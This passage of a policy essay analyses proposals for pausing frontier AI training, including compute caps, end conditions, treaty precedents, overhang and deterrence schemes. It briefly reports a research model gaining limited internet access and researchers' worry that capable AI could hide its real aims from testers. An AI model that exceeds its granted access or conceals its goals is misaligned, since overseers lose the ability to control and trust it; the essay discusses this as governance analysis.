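In these proposals, the pause is a stopgap that would end once officials had built one of the other measures to replace it, whether or not anyone had made AI safer. This condition is easier to meet than a scientific consensus. But the pause could last much longer than planned if the replacement were delayed, as the inspection system for whaling was.

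The risk limit would not need an end date, because a company could develop anything it could show to be safe enough. Lifland and colleagues give the example of keeping the risk of existential catastrophe below 1% per month. A company that stayed at 1% a month for a year would run a total risk of about 11%. Assessors would also struggle to tell 1% from 2%, because there are no past catastrophes of this kind on which to base an estimate.

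Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, asked for something milder in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He proposes three steps, not strictly in order:

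- Independent evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has committed to this whatever its competitors do.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help to be legal.
- Democratic governments try to reach a verifiable agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger. This estimates how much time pacing would add, but does not set a time limit on it. He also argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. By his reasoning, a pause is only as useful as the research people can do during it. He has a commercial interest in a plan that lets training continue, though the plan would also put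 outsiders inside his company.

*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) also includes a fallback for a world without a global deal. The leading safety-minded companies would pause together for as long as their joint lead over the next company lasted. Two companies that were two months ahead would have about two months for alignment research and would then have to release their models, even if the research was going badly.

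### No binding limit in late 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They thought the world did not yet have the "technical and governance tools" that would make slowing down possible, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to build them, but did not ask for a pause.

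Fortune (2026) reported the usual explanation for going to the government, which is that no company can credibly slow down alone without losing ground to less careful rivals. The same argument applies to countries. Many people in Washington have long believed that a pause would give China an advantage, though some experts suggest a deal with inspections, similar to nuclear arms control.

The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses the new voluntary commitments that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had made by mid-September.

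The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that AI was at the top of the agenda for a planned meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, expected the meeting to produce little agreement. A more basic difficulty, according to Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), is that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with the speed of AI.

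The US government has so far responded with studies and reporting. In October its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met for the first time. It commissioned a report on cybersecurity and biosecurity risks and on whether people can control the models, and ordered a system for reporting incidents (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Lifland and colleagues think the government could already, with little preparation, require companies to pace their work, but it does not seem to have done so.

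The Chinese government's position is harder to establish. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai have analysed an Anthropic proposal for well-resourced laboratories in several countries to pause together, subject to verification. They conclude that the pause would need both the United States and China, and they treat the proposal as part of the company's long effort to build a reputation for safety. Their analysis is academic commentary and does not commit the Chinese government to anything.

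There appears to be no binding international limit on training frontier AI, so any discussion of how an AI pause would end is about proposals. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, but doesn't stop them from training these models.

### Finke's four tests

Finke has made the most systematic attempt to compare possible endings. The analysis assumes that the NATO countries and China agree on a compute cap, that a few weaker countries stay outside, and that no member can switch off another's chips. Members would comply mainly to protect their reputations. The cap would rise in steps as the parties met relaxation conditions, and Finke judges each possible condition by four tests:

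- **Accuracy:** does it show whether the risks are really under control, even if companies try to meet it artificially or opponents of AI try to block it?
- **Verifiability:** can everyone tell when the parties have met it, and will they all trust the evidence?
- **Sovereignty:** does it leave each government a realistic way out if its view of AI changes?
- **Precedent:** has something similar worked in earlier agreements?

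These tests often conflict. A date is easy to verify but doesn't show whether AI is safe, while a judgement that AI is safe would be more accurate but much easier to dispute. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. If they feared it less, the other three tests would matter more.

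| What would loosen the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No set condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date, with a vote on extension | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A party leaves after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| An absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
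| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| An organisation writes the conditions later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Some of the grades are debatable. Finke rates the precedent for having no set condition as low in the text but medium in the table. The high grade for verifying an absence of incidents also seems generous because, as Finke notes, it can be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused the harm. One database lists 370 incidents in 2025, with 211 attributed to malicious actors. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause incidents on purpose. A few years without incidents under restricted models would be weak evidence that much stronger models were safe.

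Which way of ending a pause scores best depends on how the tests are weighted. Suppose low, medium and high are worth 1, 2 and 3 points. If the four tests count equally, the fixed date comes first with 9 points out of 12. If accuracy counts four times, sovereignty three times, verifiability twice and precedent once, progress in preparedness comes first with 23 out of 30, and the fixed date gets 19. Finke doesn't add up scores like this, but the sums show why governments less worried about AI would probably choose a date.

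Preparedness is also the hardest condition to define. A council of experts could estimate the chance of catastrophe over the next 25 years, but governments might weigh the dangers differently and resent being overruled. The council could instead judge whether developers have solved specific research problems, such as proving that a system obeys its safety rules or explaining everything that goes into a model's answers.

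Finke gives an example of a practical test that could mislead. Paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make one AI system produce harmful output, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Governments that had relaxed a limit after the first result would have done so too early.

The low ratings for precedent come from a survey of eight treaties and treaty regimes. Some temporary bans outside that survey had conditions based on evidence, with mixed results. Scientific progress ended most of the 1974 research pause but not the whaling ban.

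### Five years, then perhaps two more

Since nobody can yet define adequate preparedness, Finke recommends starting with a date and writing the conditions later:

1. The compute cap applies for five years.
2. During that time the parties set up an organisation to propose relaxation conditions. These have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse, and severe disruption to society.
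3. If the parties accept the conditions, the agreement moves to its next phase and the cap rises as they are met.
4. If the parties can't agree on conditions after five years, they may agree to continue for another two years or end the agreement.
5. A country can leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

Finke models the proposal on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members promised research first and agreed on binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses the order because AI is advancing much faster than ozone loss did. The limits would start immediately, and the parties would postpone only the decision about how to end them.

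The four-month notice period is based on how long it takes to build a data centre. The fastest frontier facility so far took about four months. If a country outside the agreement got enough chips to match the members and started building, members who gave notice then could be free of the cap by the time its data centre was ready. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 agreements.

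Four months' notice would give members much less protection from each other. They would still have large data centres running existing models, and a country that left could switch those chips to training the day its notice ended. Its former partners would have four months to prepare before a race could begin.

### Would five years be long enough?

The closest historical match is the five-year US-Soviet freeze of 1972, whose negotiators missed their deadline. A two-year extension would have carried the freeze to October 1979, four months after Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II. Even that extension might have been too short, since the Senate never approved the treaty. The limits continued because the two governments still wanted a deal and made parallel promises to observe them.

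The interim deal with Iran is more encouraging, because the parties kept extending it until they had a full agreement. Each extension gave both sides something. An AI agreement might need to offer similar benefits for renewing, such as shared access to safety research or to approved models. Finke's plan allows only one extension, as New START did, and the US and Russia had no other arrangement in place once they had used theirs.

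A short extension could also weaken the year-five deadline, as Fearon suggested happened in the 1990 trade talks. Negotiators of an AI pause who expected an extension would have less reason to make painful concessions before then.

The original cap would allow more capable models by then. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, the cap would permit abilities after five years that had first required 32 times as much compute, and after seven years, 128 times as much. Unless the parties kept lowering the cap or also restricted research, models would keep improving while the organisation wrote safety conditions for them.

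Five years is still defensible. It is long enough to set up an organisation and to learn how the limits affect safety research. Governments that would refuse a halt of several decades might accept five years, much as African coffee growers accepted small quotas because they could soon renegotiate them. History gives less reason to think that an end date would produce the missing agreement on safety.

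### What if the parties can't agree by year five?

Finke leaves open what happens if the parties disagree about both the conditions and whether to extend. The limits would presumably lapse, since the first term ends after five years and an extension needs the parties' consent.

NATO's 32 members and China, 33 governments in all, would have to agree. If each were 95% likely to accept a given extension, independently of the others, the chance that all would accept is about 18%. Governments would influence each other, so the real chance could be much higher. But the objections of two countries were enough to end the ban on digital customs duties.

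A country that expected to win a renewed race would gain the most from deadlock. To leave in year three, it would have to give notice and cite extraordinary events. By year five, it could keep objecting to the proposed conditions, perhaps with respectable technical arguments, and the limits would end without it having to withdraw.

It is hard to predict which country would have more to gain from ending the cap. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so it might be the United States. Alexander thinks China would welcome an agreement partly because an enforced tie is better than losing. After five years under the same cap, though, China might have caught up, and both governments might think they could win.

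AI companies that expected to profit from faster development would also gain, and they would know when to lobby. Smaller members might threaten to block an extension to get concessions on something else, as several countries did over digital duties. People who wanted long-lasting limits would be in a weak position, because holding out for very strict conditions could leave them with no limits at all. They would do better to accept conditions they thought too loose.

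Finke suggests that a smaller group of countries could decide if unanimity seemed unlikely. If only the United States and China had to agree, and each were 95% likely to, the chance of agreement would rise to about 90%. But those two are the most likely to disagree, and the other members would have to trust them with the decision.

The agreement could also specify what happens in a deadlock, such as the cap doubling every year from year five until the parties agreed on something else. Because the cap would loosen each year, supporters of strict limits would have a reason to compromise. A country that wanted to race would gain less from blocking a new agreement, because it would have to wait five more years for a cap 32 times as high. The naval treaty of 1936 had a similar rule for the size of battleship guns.

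## Would a temporary AI pause become permanent?

Finke's compute cap would lapse after five years, or seven at most, unless governments agreed on how to relax it. Many other proposals for an AI pause have no end date, so the limits would continue until somebody lifted them. Critics give four reasons to think nobody would: developers might never be able to prove that a new system is safe, the bodies enforcing the pause might become too powerful, governments might keep putting off the decision, and investors might not come back.

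The concern is that a pause would continue after resuming had become the better choice. A long pause is not necessarily too long. If researchers needed 20 years to make advanced AI safe, a 20-year pause would have worked as intended.

### Nobody could prove a new system safe

Matthew Barnett, who studies the future of AI, made this argument in a 2023 online debate about AI pauses. He gave a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date.

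Many safety researchers worry that a capable AI system could hide its real aims even under close examination, so passing tests would not prove that it was safe. Barnett argued that if governments demanded proof before lifting a pause, developers would not have it in six months and might not for decades, so governments would extend the pause by default. Meanwhile, the overhang would keep growing, which could make governments more afraid to end the pause. People who disliked AI for other reasons, such as fear of losing their jobs, might also campaign to keep it in place.

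Barnett sorted past moratoria into those that were quickly lifted and those that became indefinite bans. He put the 1958 pause in nuclear testing in the second group because a 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere. But the pause had already collapsed in 1961. His two groups leave out pauses that break down, an important omission when the parties are military rivals.

His argument also depends on governments demanding proof, though they let airlines fly new aircraft on much weaker evidence. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026) argues that even an ideally run world should not demand proof, because it faces other dangers while it waits. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, would have governments weigh the benefits of further delay against its drawbacks at each new level of AI ability.

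Carlsmith also describes how a pause could last too long because countries that agree it is time to resume have no approval system they all trust. To judge whether a new model is safe, inspectors may need to see the developer's secret methods. A regulator within one country can probably keep those secrets, but in a treaty between the United States and China, each government would expect the other's inspectors to pass them on. Whaling countries had a similar problem when the commission accepted a method for setting safe catches but never agreed on inspections.

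Some supporters of a halt accept much of Barnett's prediction and see nothing wrong with it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a treaty of unlimited duration, although they seem to want people to build superintelligence eventually. Whether a halt should last that long depends partly on how dangerous AI is. If building superintelligence now would almost certainly kill everyone, as they believe, governments should keep the halt until somebody shows that it is safe to proceed, however long that takes. If the probability is closer to 1%, the same standard could deprive the world of large benefits for little gain in safety.

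### Enforcement that outlasts its purpose

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in the same 2023 debate that governments would probably never agree on a global pause. She thought that if they did, the global authority needed to enforce it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny.

Barnett explained how this might happen. The price of computing had halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, and researchers kept finding ways to train models with less computing. He estimated that developers might eventually train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations, the highest limit in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues. That much computing cost around $1 million in 2023, so inspectors would then have to watch small groups of researchers with modest equipment as well as large data centres. He thought that only something like a global police state could do this for more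 than a few decades, and that its political effects could outlast the pause.

This argument about the harms of a permanent pause also gives a reason to doubt that a pause would be permanent, because most governments would probably abandon it before they accepted a global police state.

Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leading developer's computing power could match the most advanced systems from before the pause in a little over two years. A project with 1% would need about four and a half. Algorithms might improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers would have less computing power for experiments. Carlsmith thinks that a large group of countries could probably hold a pause for at least a few years, but that secret research on algorithms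 could cause a pause lasting decades to fail.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how changes in AI development and world events could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. The institute, which favours a long halt, is therefore worried that governments will lose the chance to impose one.

In its first few years, a pause could rely on methods closer to ordinary arms control, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, and large data centres are hard to hide. International inspectors have checked nuclear plants for decades without becoming a world government. The danger Belrose and Barnett describe would grow if governments tried to maintain the pause after dangerous AI had become cheap to train.

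Concentrated power is one of Carlsmith's main concerns too, especially if one country used military superiority to impose a pause on the rest. He suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, making them work openly, and using sunset clauses to keep them from becoming entrenched. Inspectors' powers would have to last at least as long as the pause, or nobody could check whether governments were complying.

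### How long should a pause last?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculates how long people alive today should want to wait before superintelligence is launched. His earlier work drew attention to its dangers, and he now compares launching it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If it goes well, better medicine keeps their yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, so they live for another 1,400 years on average. Suppose the only choice is to launch now or never, and x is the chance that launching kills everyone. Launching gives people a longer expected life if

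(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

A pause adds a third choice, which is to wait while researchers reduce the danger. Some people die of other causes in the meantime. The best wait, in years, is

t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the starting risk that a launch kills everyone, r is the rate at which research reduces that risk, m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), and m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400). If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch immediately. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results:

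| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and research reduces it slowly. Fast research soon makes further waiting unnecessary, and if research is very slow, waiting lowers the risk too little to be worthwhile.

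The formula also gives the risk at which people should stop waiting. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, they should launch once the chance of killing everyone has fallen to about 19%, and if research cuts it by only 1% a year, they should launch at about 69%. Few governments would lift a pause at those odds, and nearly everyone else could still want to extend a pause that was already far too long by Bostrom's calculation.

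These results depend heavily on the assumptions:

- Only people alive today count. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, while Carlsmith calls ignoring them "a morally glaring omission".
- Success brings very long lives. If it added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk in the launch-or-never model would fall from 97% to 33%.
- A year of life is worth the same whenever it comes. If people value each later year 3% less, the best wait for a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year changes from nothing to 29 years.
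- The death rate is a constant 2.5% a year, which is what an average of 40 remaining years implies. The actual rate is about 0.75%, the figure Carlsmith uses.

The last assumption overstates the harm of waiting in the early years. With a death rate of 0.75%, the best wait rises from about 9 years to about 20 for a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Twenty years is somewhat too long, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

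Carlsmith does a similar calculation that also gives weight to the survival of civilisation. He estimates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points. If the risk started at 50% and fell by a tenth each year, this rule would justify waiting 15 to 37 years. Carlsmith doubts that research would keep producing such gains for decades, so he concludes only that a delay of at least a few years would probably be worthwhile.

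In his paper, Bostrom favours moving quickly at first under many of his assumptions, but he also favours pausing later. In a more detailed version of the model, researchers learn the most about safety in the first weeks or months after they have a system capable enough to launch. They keep making fast progress for perhaps another year, and then the gains shrink. The best pause therefore usually starts as soon as such a system exists and lasts from a few months to a few years. Bostrom also writes that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless treats the paper as a case for accelerating AI, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

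### How a short pause could harden into a ban

Bostrom warns that a moratorium meant to be brief could turn into a "de facto permaban", and he describes two ways this might happen. One is procrastination. Governments might keep postponing a launch, just as a swimmer who intends to get into cold water may keep deciding to wait another minute.

A pause could also become permanent without anyone being inconsistent. The people who decide when to launch AI are rarely very old or very ill, so they may personally benefit from waiting a few decades while it becomes safer. By then, new people of about the same age will be in charge and will have the same reason to wait, so the launch could be postponed forever.

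Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this. He is more worried about a world with one dominant power, or an international body that has wide freedom to choose the date. The risk therefore depends on who is pausing:

- A company that uses up its lead over its competitors has to stop pausing when one of them catches up.
- A national moratorium can last longer, and is more likely to last too long if it comes from a political movement that treats superintelligence as shameful.
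- A tightly enforced global ban has the highest risk of becoming permanent, because no developer anywhere could continue.

A loosely enforced ban is easier to end than a strictly enforced one, but the countries and companies that ignore it may be the least careful.

Competition may also be weaker than Bostrom suggests in his reply. Carlsmith gives an example in which a country thinks there is a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If both countries think this, each might prefer to wait as long as the other does, despite the commercial and military gains from going first. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, neither side gains by cheating while the other cooperates.

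A pause based on shared fear could last a long time, but not necessarily longer than it should. If researchers reduced the danger, each government would have less to fear from resuming development, and the gains would matter more. The pause would then continue only if governments disbelieved the research, couldn't verify it, or wanted the pause for some other reason.

### Would the money come back?

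A fourth argument that a pause would become permanent is economic. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), an essay on the LessWrong forum, argues that AI has advanced quickly because investors keep putting in more money. A pause would break that momentum and frighten investors, and restarting would be difficult. AI would then improve only as fast as chips did. In wolajacy's view, a pause now would probably bring an "AI winter", a long period of little funding and interest, and superintelligence might never arrive.

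A lot of money is at stake. More than $3.1 trillion has gone into American AI, much of it borrowed, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The AI trade is too big not to fail* (2026). AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026) describes optimism about AI as the main reason American share prices had risen over the previous year. A pause could bankrupt companies that borrowed heavily because they expected fast growth.

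But the boom may end without a pause. In *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?*, Krugman (2026) predicts that companies will have to postpone or cancel many planned projects because lenders are becoming reluctant to lend. If that happened during a pause, people might wrongly blame the pause for all the lost investment.

Even if a pause drove investment away, the technology would remain, and investment could return. Funding for AI research fell sharply in the 1970s and again around 1990, but eventually recovered both times. Investors would also know much more about what AI can do than they did then. Chips would probably keep improving during a pause. At the rate Belrose cited, computing per dollar doubles every two and a half years, so a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $60 million after ten years. The longer the pause lasted, the less money developers would need to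 match the training runs they were doing when it began. Chips might improve more slowly if AI developers bought fewer of them, but chip companies have other customers.

The debt could even shorten a pause. Lenders and shareholders would lose money every month, so they would have a strong reason to lobby to end it. Their influence might fade after several years, once they had written off the losses and moved their money elsewhere. The investment argument is therefore a much better reason to expect a slow restart than to expect none.

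### The short halts of 2026

Three halts to frontier AI work or products took place in 2026, and all of them ended within weeks.

| Halt | Who imposed it | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June to 1 July | US Commerce Department | Access to Anthropic's two most advanced models | 19 days |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results | 2 weeks |
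| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days |

In June the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw the models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The government then restricted OpenAI's best models too, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026). Axios reported the August pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026).

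OpenAI's September pause followed an incident in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It has also built a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

These cases show that a developer can stop frontier work for a few weeks and start again, but they are little evidence of whether a treaty would end. OpenAI chose to stop and could resume without asking anyone. In the Anthropic case, a single government could reverse its own order. Competitors kept working throughout, so each week of delay obviously hurt the company that had stopped. OpenAI also had a specific fault to fix in September, whereas a treaty would probably depend on the much broader question of whether advanced AI is safe.

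The June order stopped people from using finished models, whereas many proposed treaties would let customers keep using existing models while developers stopped training better ones. None of the three halts lasted long enough for new institutions or businesses to depend on it.

### How AI compares with the bans that lasted

The whaling ban lasted mainly because it continues unless members vote to lift it, and the voting rule makes that hard. The Swiss ban on modified crops lasted mainly because it had organised supporters and cost little. Germany's reactors stayed closed partly because restarting them became so hard.

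An AI treaty could easily have the same default and voting rule as the whaling ban. If it had no end date and required both the United States and China to approve any loosening, either could keep the limits in place. But a blocked government might leave, which would do much more damage than Japan did by leaving the whaling commission. Other countries could keep protecting whales after Japan left, but the remaining members of an AI treaty might feel they had to start training again to avoid falling behind.

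The organised interests are harder to predict. Workers who feared for their jobs, campaigners, the inspectors employed to enforce the pause, and perhaps some AI companies might want to keep it. A company with one of the best approved models would not have to compete with better new models during the pause, much as licensed plumbers benefit from rules that keep out new plumbers.

Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, argues that American voters want a pause on AI itself. David Krueger is an AI researcher who founded Evitable, an organisation concerned with AI risk. On 3 November, voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). But Capital B reported that opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Someone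 can vote against a nearby data centre without wanting to stop AI everywhere, so the results are weak evidence for Krueger's view. They do show that local opposition could slow a restart after a national pause ended.

The groups that would gain from resuming are much stronger than those that wanted to grow modified crops in Switzerland. They include some of the world's richest companies, their investors, and armed forces that expect AI to give them an advantage. Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's call in September to slow down, while Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia opposed it. But a company that supports a modest slowdown might not accept a long halt that would threaten its main business.

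Restarting AI development would probably be easier than reopening a German reactor. If companies could keep running existing models, they would keep most of their data centres, engineers and customers. Restarting would be harder if the agreement also banned research into better algorithms, because researchers would move to other fields. It would be harder still if governments destroyed chips or closed the factories that make them. Krueger wants to target chips, which could make a pause easier to enforce but harder to end.

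An AI pause seems less likely than the whaling ban was to last 40 years, because the gains from ending it are much larger. A pause that lasts several years too long seems more plausible, since governments could disagree for that long about evidence or inspections without anyone wanting a permanent ban.

### Which proposals would make permanence more likely?

| Proposal | If nobody acts | What would end or loosen the limit | How it could last too long |
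|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Continues | Broad scientific agreement and strong public support | Nobody is responsible for judging either condition |
| Treaty by Scher and colleagues | Continues | Working safety methods, controls on misuse, and a joint global project | A required member could refuse to join the project |
| Second halt in Plan A | Continues | Very high confidence that AI systems are aligned | Governments could keep asking for more certainty |
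| Company pause by Lifland and colleagues | Continues | Officials finish a replacement measure | Officials could take years to finish it |
| Finke's compute cap | Lapses after five years, or seven if extended | The deadline, or earlier relaxation under agreed conditions | Governments could replace it with a stricter agreement |

The Statement on Superintelligence has the wording most likely to produce a permanent ban, because it sets two conditions without a measurable standard for either. But it is only a statement of principle, and it would not bind anyone until lawmakers turned it into rules.

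Among the detailed proposals, the treaty by Scher and colleagues has the most features that could make it permanent. It has no end date, its conditions depend partly on governments creating a new institution, and its limits on research would make restarting harder. Its adjustable thresholds provide some protection against permanence, but much less if the United States and China can each block a change.

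Negotiators could lower the risk without giving that treaty an end date. They could name who would judge the evidence, let a majority loosen the thresholds, and exclude conditions that one country could block by refusing to take part. Scher and colleagues might reasonably resist some of these changes, because if superintelligence would probably kill everyone, lifting the halt a year too early could be far worse than keeping it a decade too long.

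## Would a temporary AI pause end in a faster race?

A pause could leave developers with an overhang large enough to make the race afterward faster than the one before it, whether the pause ends on schedule or because a government withdraws.

### What builds up during a pause

An overhang has several parts:

- Chips: companies that still run existing models for customers will keep buying chips, which they can later use for training.
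- Unused algorithms: researchers may keep finding better training methods that nobody may use at full scale. Under Plan A, companies would publish their methods and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. A country that left could start using all the banned ones at once.
- Trained staff: engineers who run and study the approved models stay in practice. Plan A would also let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, so many more teams would know how to build a frontier model.
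- Secret preparation: a government can write code, plan training runs and hide chips before it breaks an agreement, much as the Soviet Union prepared its 1961 nuclear tests during the testing pause.

Chips are the easiest thing for negotiators to control, because inspectors can count them in a large data centre. Inspectors can't measure what engineers know or find a plan on somebody's laptop.

### How a year of progress could shrink to two weeks

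The researcher Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) that Plan A could make a later race much more dangerous. The plan would stop AI just short of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation quickly builds a better one. Meanwhile, the world would keep building data centres, which Davidson compares to dry wood stacked inside a city that has just halted a fire at its gates.

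His estimate has four steps:

1. From 2030 to 2033, the world's computing power for AI grows about fivefold a year, or about 100-fold in total.
2. Growth then slows, but computing power rises another 100-fold by 2040.
3. Each tenfold rise makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, according to the AI Futures Project.
4. The first 100-fold rise is two tenfold rises, so a breakdown in 2033 leads to an explosion 5 × 5 = 25 times faster. By 2040 there have been four tenfold rises, which makes it 5⁴ = 625 times faster, or roughly 600.

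The third step matters most, and nobody has yet been able to observe AI research with no people involved. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that speed rises only with the square root of computing power, so a tenfold rise makes progress about 3.2 times faster. This is how long an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take under different assumptions:

| Speed-up from each tenfold rise in computing power | Breakdown in 2033 | Breakdown in 2040 |
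|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 months | 3 weeks |
| 3.2 times (Gan) | 5 weeks | 4 days |
| 5 times (AI Futures Project) | 2 weeks | 14 hours |

The shortest times are hard to believe, because some experiments and training runs would probably take a while no matter how many chips a developer had. But even in the top row, governments would have much less time to react.

Davidson also expects more countries and companies to acquire enough chips and know-how to start an explosion of their own. Each would have to trust all the others not to start one, and any that suspected a rival of doing so in secret might decide to go first.

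A faster restart would not cancel out the whole delay. In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating the engineering of AI models to outperforming human scientists in every field. Computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause. If a pause lasts d months and nobody improves AI during it, the same progress afterwards takes

t = (12 ÷ ln 2) × ln(1 + 1.83 ÷ 2^(d ÷ 12))

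months. This gives:

| Length of pause | Time needed after restarting | Total time | Delay compared with no pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 18 months | none |
| 1 year | 11 months | 23 months | 5 months |
| 2 years | 6.5 months | 30.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 3 years | 3.6 months | 39.6 months | 21.6 months |
| 5 years | 1 month | 61 months | 43 months |

A five-year pause would therefore postpone the most advanced AI by about three and a half years. But the most dangerous period would last one month instead of 18, and people would have to learn most of what they wanted to know about safety before it began.

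### Would governments destroy the data centres?

The AI Futures Project knew about this problem and designed Plan A to create "a regime of mutually assured compute destruction". The American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and the Chinese ones would be in Canada, within reach of the United States. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. If either country caught the other cheating, it could stop sending the messages and destroy the other's data centres.

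The scheme aims to make progress reversible, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the scenario's co-author Daniel Kokotajlo. It would destroy chips added since the deal, and putting those chips in third countries should allow this without starting a world war.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already proposed similar deterrence, in which states sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI. Their version relies on data centres being fairly easy to sabotage wherever they are, whereas Plan A would have countries deliberately make their data centres vulnerable.

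Davidson has three objections. Inspectors might be too slow, since an intelligence explosion could be over within days. A cheating country could also copy its new model and research to a safe place just before it lost its data centres, which would give it a head start in rebuilding. It could also use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the inspection equipment, so Davidson wants AI systems everywhere to have safeguards against being used this way.

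Destroying the data centres might also take too long. The cheating country could disable the chips' shut-off mechanism in advance and fly in troops to defend the sites. That risk would be lower if its forces were kept well away from its data centres. A third strong competitor would add more problems. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within China's reach, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy them, and China and Europe might cheat together.

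Davidson worries most that a government would decide not to carry out the threat. Under nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because the other would retaliate. The same logic would work against Plan A, because China would expect to lose its own data centres if it destroyed the American ones. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the United States could quickly rebuild. By the late 2030s these might make up most of both economies.

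The destruction might not even help China in the race that followed. In Plan A's forecast for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power and China has 20%. Both countries also have stored chips that the scheme doesn't threaten. These are divided between them in the same ratio as before the deal, when the United States had 80% and China had 8%. If both sides destroyed everything else, China's computing power would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth.

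On these figures, the United States would regain a large lead by carrying out its own threat, so it has a reason to do so. The scheme might therefore deter China more than it deters the United States, which would make it hard to persuade China to agree.

A threat can still work if the other side isn't sure it is real. Many governments would not take even a one-in-five chance of losing most of their economy. But a government that expected to gain permanent superiority within a week might take that risk, especially if it thought its rival was about to do the same.

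Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres automatically if they detected cheating. That would make the threat more believable, but one false alarm could wreck two economies. Governments would also give AI control of weapons during a pause they had agreed to because they didn't yet trust AI.

### Limiting hardware first

Davidson suggests instead stopping the construction of data centres and chip factories and letting AI improve slowly through better methods. If the deal broke down, nobody would have thousands of times more chips than when it began.

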